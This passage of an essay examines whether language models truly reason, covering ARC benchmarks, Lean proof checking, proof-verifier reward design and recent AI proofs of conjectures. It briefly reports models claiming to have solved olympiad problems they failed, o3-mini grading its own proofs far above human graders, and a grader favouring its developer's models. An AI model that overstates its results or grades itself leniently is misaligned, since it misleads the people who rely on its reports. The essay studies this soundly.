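The researchers support their view with a theorem. In simplified form, and ignoring a term that shrinks as the training set grows, it is

error on the test ≤ error in training + 2BΔ

Here B is the largest possible error on one question, and Δ measures how much the test questions differ from the training questions, from 0 if both come from the same distribution to 1 if they don't overlap. The theorem guarantees that a model won't do much worse on a test that closely resembles its training, but it doesn't imply that the model must do badly on a test that differs. For a new combination, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error, so every network satisfies it, including one that has learned the rule perfectly. So only the experiments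 can show whether models generalise, and they cover mostly small models with narrow training.

### The right picture from the wrong rule

A model can answer an unfamiliar question correctly by using a rule that won't work on the next one. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles test simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

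The researchers, mostly at the Santa Fe Institute and including Melanie Mitchell, asked models to produce the new grid and state the rule in words. The models saw each grid as a table of digits that stood for colours. With a medium reasoning budget and access to Python, o3 got 75.6 percent of the grids right, compared with 73 percent for people. But about 27 percent of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. The figure was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7 percent for people.

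In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the digits that appear least often. This rule fits every example and happens to give the right answer, but it depends on which digit stands for which colour. Reassigning the digits could change the rule's answer without changing the picture.

Claude's rule fits the examples, just as "quus" fits the past sums in Saul Kripke's thought experiment. It is a bad choice only because people who see the picture would expect a rule about position. The comparison with people is also imperfect, since they saw pictures rather than digits, and the researchers couldn't classify about 19 percent of the rules behind people's correct grids. The models' methods aren't settled either. Each model tried 48 puzzles three times, and its rule fell into the same category all three times on only a little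 over half of the puzzles the researchers could compare.

In over 90 percent of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, the grid matched the rule the model stated. The stated rule is therefore reasonable evidence here of the rule the model used, though the model could still have produced the answer first and then a rule to fit it.

Scoring only the grids overestimated the models' grasp of the rules when they read digits but underestimated it when they saw images. With images and Python, o3 got only 29.2 percent of the grids right but stated the intended rule 40 percent of the time. It often understood the change but failed to draw it, for example because it misjudged the size of the grid.

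### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designed the benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) partly because developers could train models for its earlier, fixed puzzles. The new benchmark puts the solver in a small game without instructions. The solver has to explore, work out what its actions do and what the goal is, and then plan how to reach it. On a preview of the games, people scored 100 percent and leading models 0, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, leading models still scored under 1 percent.

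OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

A model probably could not do this by recalling solutions to games it had already seen. A game is also more likely than a single-answer puzzle to reveal a wrong guess about the rules, because the next action will often have an unexpected result. Unlike the March scores, the November scores are therefore some evidence that the newest models can solve problems that are not close to their training data. That evidence is weaker if developers had by then trained models on similar games. Every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine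 accepted that failures found in older or smaller models may not occur in the newest ones.

Still, a model can win a game with a rule that is only good enough for that game. Researchers could test for this with Beger and colleagues' method, by asking the model to state the rules after it wins, then changing the colours or layout in a way that should make no difference and seeing whether it still wins. In preliminary experiments on the two earlier ARC benchmarks, Beger and colleagues found signs that models had overfitted to the digits normally used to represent colours.

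A score on these games may also reflect the setup, as well as the model's ability to find and follow a new rule. *ARC-AGI-3* noted in March that models struggled to perform consistently without a lot of outside support, known as scaffolding. Astra's two scores, almost 30 points apart, suggest that this is still partly true.

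## Can outside checking make a model's reasoning valid?

A game gives a model feedback on its moves, but winning doesn't show that the reasoning behind the moves was valid. In mathematics, a proof assistant can show that a finished argument is valid. This program checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step fails. Between early 2025 and the end of 2026, language models went from failing olympiad problems to proving famous conjectures, and proof assistants checked many of the new proofs.

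### How a proof assistant works

Lean is the proof assistant behind most of these results. This is a complete Lean proof that q follows from p and "p implies q":

```
example (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (h : p → q) : q :=
  h hp
```

The first line introduces two propositions, p and q. It assumes a proof hp of p and a proof h of "p implies q", and ends with the goal, q. The second line is the proof. Lean treats a proof of "p implies q" as a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q, so applying h to hp gives a proof of q. If someone wrote "hp h" instead, Lean would reject it, because hp isn't a function.

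In Lewis Carroll's dialogue, the tortoise keeps demanding that the step from the premises to the conclusion be added as a further premise. Lean avoids this regress because the step is a rule built into the program. But Lean doesn't supply missing premises. Given only that Ann is taller than Bo and Bo is taller than Cy, it would reject "Ann is taller than Cy" until someone added transitivity or defined heights as numbers.

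A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks each finished proof. A person, a search program or a language model can produce the proof by any method, including guesswork, because the kernel checks only the result.

### What the check leaves open

Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone formalising the height puzzle includes the rules that "taller than" is transitive and that nobody is taller than themselves, but also adds "Cy is taller than Ann" by mistake. The premises now contradict one another, and in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement. Lean would accept a proof that Cy is shortest and also a proof that Cy is tallest.

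People therefore have to read the statement even if nobody reads the proof. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) shows what this involves. An operator is a rule that sends each point of a space to a point in the same space while respecting addition and scaling. For decades, mathematicians had asked whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero. In December 2026, Anthropic published a proof by one of its Claude models that the answer is no.

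The auditors first checked that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces, where angles are defined, rather than the wider class of Banach spaces. Mathematicians had found counterexamples in Banach spaces in the 1980s, so a proof about those could have been valid without being new. The auditors also deleted the word "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, and confirmed that Lean then rejected the proof. Finally, they ran the original proof through three separately written kernels. It passed all three, used only Lean's three standard axioms and contained no "sorry", the command that lets an author leave a gap.

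This kind of check can settle disputes that written arguments leave open. In 2023, two mathematicians each posted a manuscript arguing that every such operator has an invariant subspace. One was Per Enflo, who had found a counterexample in Banach spaces. Claude's proof shows that the conclusion of both manuscripts is false.

A paper can also claim more than its formal proof covers. In December 2026, OpenAI published six papers about spaces with the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, so calculus works differently on them. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted the proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI also argues in the papers that there are infinitely many, but the Lean check doesn't cover that argument.

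Translating ordinary proofs into Lean used to take experts years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Meta used AI to translate 26 textbooks in May 2026, but the translations contained many errors. In September, Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that the translation worked. By November, the same job took 30 hours. A startup called Axiom Math then translated the classification of finite simple groups, a proof tens of thousands of pages long that no human had fully understood. The startup found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

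### Rewards for answers, steps and proofs

Developers can also use checking to train a model. The simplest method is to reward right final answers, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. This can reward flawed logic that happens to reach the right number, and most theorems have no final number to compare. Rewarding final answers may also teach bad habits. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, describe a model that correctly worked out that every even number satisfied a condition, then boxed only the number 2 as its final answer. They attribute this to training that expects one boxed answer to every problem.

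In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark each step of a model's solutions as right or wrong, then trained a second model to predict the marks. The second model was better at picking correct solutions out of many attempts than a model trained only on final answers. Math-Shepherd, another method from that year, used no human markers. It had a model finish the solution several times from a given step and counted how often the model reached the right answer. But a model can recover from a wrong step, so a high count doesn't mean the step is valid.

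In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, called the verifier, to judge whole proofs written in ordinary language. Experts scored sample proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor gaps and 0 if fundamentally flawed. The verifier had to list each proof's problems and predict its score, and it received a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the experts' score.

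The verifier could still be rewarded for correctly predicting a low score while justifying it with problems that didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the listed problems were real, and included its judgements in the reward. The average quality rating of the verifier's reports then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the checking model itself supplied those ratings.

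The researchers then trained a model to write proofs and assess them. If the output is in the right format, the reward is

reward = 0.76 × P + 0.24 × (1 − |S − P|) × Q

P is the verifier's score for the proof, S is the score the model gives its own proof, and Q is the quality of its self-assessment. If the model writes a worthless proof and gives it a perfect score, P is 0 and S is 1, so the reward is 0. If it accurately describes the flaws instead, the reward is 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets a reward of 1. Honest self-assessment increases the reward as long as the verifier is right, but a flawed proof that the verifier mistakenly accepts can also get a reward of up to 1.

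For hard problems, the model wrote 64 proofs, assessed each one 64 times and revised the best. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 assessments. If each assessment independently had a 90 percent chance of missing a flaw, all 64 would miss it only about 0.1 percent of the time. But the same model wrote and assessed the proofs, so it may miss some flaws however many times it checks, much as voting failed on the hard moves in Checker Jumping.

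Human experts graded the results. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90.

### Guessing until something passes

Lean reliably checks whether each step of a proof follows, so a system can safely let a model guess. The model proposes a proof, and Lean either accepts it or reports an error, in which case the model tries again. If a model finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one in 5,000 independent attempts. About five of those 5,000 proofs would be valid, and Lean filters out the rest so that the user doesn't have to search through them.

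Outside checking can guarantee that the reasoning a system puts forward is valid, even if the model inside it is usually wrong. Under Lawrence and Maasch's definition, the model and Lean together would count as a valid reasoner even if the model alone did not. The pair accepts a conclusion only when it follows by exact application of a rule, and the definition allows the system to choose steps at random.

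Checking a proof with Lean doesn't make the model's own computation any more like the proof. Training the model on Lean's verdicts could indirectly make it more like the proof, because a model that had learned the rules would need fewer guesses. But Lean checks only the finished proof, so its verdict can't show whether training has had this effect.

### From failed olympiads to new theorems

In early 2025, models were poor at writing proofs. Petrov and colleagues gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and had experts grade every solution. Seven models scored under 5 percent, and the best scored 30 percent. Many of these models did about as well as top students in contests that ask only for a numerical answer.

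The most common faults were gaps and false steps in the logic. Models called crucial steps trivial, or checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held. They also almost always wrote that they had solved the problem, whereas people who fail an olympiad problem usually know they have failed.

Within months, reasoning models were winning gold medals at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as Quanta Magazine notes. By November, DeepSeek's model could usually identify the real flaws in the proofs it failed to complete.

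Olympiad problems have known solutions, but the unit distance problem did not. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found an arrangement that did slightly better, with

n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards 0 as n grows, and he conjectured that this would be true of every arrangement. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above 0. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

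Erdős's arrangement can be understood using the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems with more symmetries, and used existing theorems to show that suitable systems exist. Mathematicians outside OpenAI checked the proof. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics and no added software for searching through proofs. Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Lean was not involved either.

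In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture, from 1991, is that waves can focus most sharply only briefly. It implies two other central conjectures, including Kakeya's, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction. The model produced the proof on 18 October and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In December, Claude produced a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, with 3,753 lines of Lean.

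### Could stitching be enough?

A model can't have retrieved its disproof of a conjecture that most experts believed, because no such proof existed yet. Earlier reports of AI breakthroughs were sometimes less impressive. The blog Live in the Future recalls an episode in October 2025 when supposedly new solutions to Erdős problems turned out to be in the literature already.

However, Subbarao Kambhampati's retrieval hypothesis allows for new proofs. He told Quanta Magazine that a model can succeed by "stitching together" a plausible result from familiar-looking steps if something else can verify it. He thinks this explains why models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where it is possible to check whether a proof is right or a program works.

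Some of the new proofs look like combinations of familiar pieces. The number theory behind the unit distance result was well known to specialists, though not to most people who worked on the problem. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who wrote about the result, said that finding it required spending serious time on the problem, betting that Erdős was wrong, thinking of moving his construction to other number systems, and knowing enough of the theory to make it work. He credited the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

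The computer scientist Henry Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, gives a similar description of an AI proof that solved one of his favourite open problems. The proof started where his 2016 paper stopped, then used tricks that he thinks specialists in other fields probably know, at least collectively. The local smoothing proof may be harder for the retrieval view to explain. According to the journalist 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, it depends on a new auxiliary equation, though a new equation can be a variation on old ones.

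A rough calculation shows that a checker can't make up for blind stitching. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and each step has 100 plausible candidates. That gives 10⁴⁰ combinations, too many for any checker to test. If the model instead picks the right step 70 percent of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 1,250 attempts, and a checker can easily find the one that works. Checking after each step wouldn't make blind stitching workable, because most valid steps don't lead toward the conclusion.

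So testing can make up for a model's mistakes only if the model is already good at choosing steps relevant to the conclusion. This ability is a large part of what people mean by mathematical reasoning, and mathematicians also work mostly by combining known techniques. Kambhampati could still be right that models learn it from examples and lack a general procedure. But the results make it much harder to defend the claim that models are closer to pattern matching than to reasoning, unless the patterns are so abstract that the difference hardly matters.

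The unit distance proof is better evidence on this point than a proof found by trial and error with Lean, because the model had to keep a long argument valid without a program to reject its mistakes. It doesn't show that the model is reliable, because OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems and people still had to check whether its proof was right.

### Finding a proof and justifying it

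In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery from the context of justification. A mathematician might guess a theorem in a dream and write a proof the next morning. The dream doesn't count against her proof, but the proof doesn't show that she reasoned well while dreaming.

AI companies now sometimes publish a proof separately from the account of how it was found. In August 2026, Anthropic released Claude's paper on a result about the Riemann zeta function, along with a formal version, Claude's explanation of how it had reached the result, and transcripts of the process. Lean can verify the formal version, but the explanation could still be as inaccurate as Claude's account of carrying the 1. The transcripts are a better record of the search, but they omit anything the network did without writing it down.

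A checked proof is about as strong as evidence gets that a model's answer conforms to rational structure. It is only indirect evidence that the model's process conforms, and almost no evidence that its written reasoning is faithful to that process. Anyone deciding whether to trust the same model's next unchecked argument would still need to know how it found this one.

A valid proof can also leave people without an explanation they can follow. Yuen presumes that the proof of his problem is correct because it has a Lean version, but he expects to need time to digest it. He calls the account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". OpenAI describes its October manuscripts as a form of "raw research data". Outside mathematicians wrote a companion paper to explain the unit distance proof. In it, Bloom asks whether the proof taught anyone something new about the problem and answers with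 "a moderated yes", because the proof suggests that number theory has more to offer this part of geometry than anyone had suspected.

### When no program can check the argument

Outside formal mathematics and programming, something else has to check a model's reasoning. Experts are the obvious choice, but they are slow, and there are too few of them. Even in mathematics, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that research-level proofs in ordinary language are hard to verify without expert review.

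Using models as checkers is cheaper but riskier. Petrov and colleagues gave three models a marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of good marking, and had them grade the olympiad proofs. Human graders had given o3-mini's proofs an average total of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, came closer to the human grades but gave OpenAI's models 41.3 percent more points than it gave others, relative to the human graders.

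Newer models can still disagree about a plain calculation. In July 2026, the blogger minimaxir (2026) asked a range of models to check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when maps built from polynomials can be reversed. Seven confirmed it, and five rejected it, arguing that the Jacobian determinant wasn't constant. Ordinary algebra can settle whether it is. The blogger didn't know enough mathematics to find the flaw in the five models' arguments, and most people who use a model as a checker will be in the same position.

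DeepSeek's verifier shows that training can produce much better graders, but that training relied on experts whose scores were a good guide to validity. Mathematicians largely agree about what makes a proof complete, but doctors may disagree about whether the evidence supports a diagnosis, and judges about whether a precedent applies. A grader trained on doctors' or judges' verdicts could learn to reward arguments that persuade them, and a model trained against that grader would learn to write such arguments.

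Forecasts can be checked against events, as they are in the Metaculus contests, but a single outcome can't prove a 70 percent forecast right or wrong. Judging whether the probabilities were accurate requires a long series of forecasts.

A formal check can also cover part of an argument. A bank could write its lending rules in Lean and require a proof that each decision follows from the rules and the facts on file. This would prevent decisions that broke the stated rules. The proof wouldn't show that the file was accurate, that the rules were fair, or that the applicant's postcode hadn't influenced how a model described her income.

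Everyday reasons fit formal proof even less well. Adding a premise to a valid proof never makes it invalid, but new information can defeat an ordinary reason. Learning that Cy stooped under the door frame, for example, would defeat the inference from Bo's bumped head. One could make that inference valid by adding the premises that Cy didn't stoop, that Bo wasn't wearing a tall hat, and so on. Lean could then check the inference, but someone would still have to think of the premises to add.
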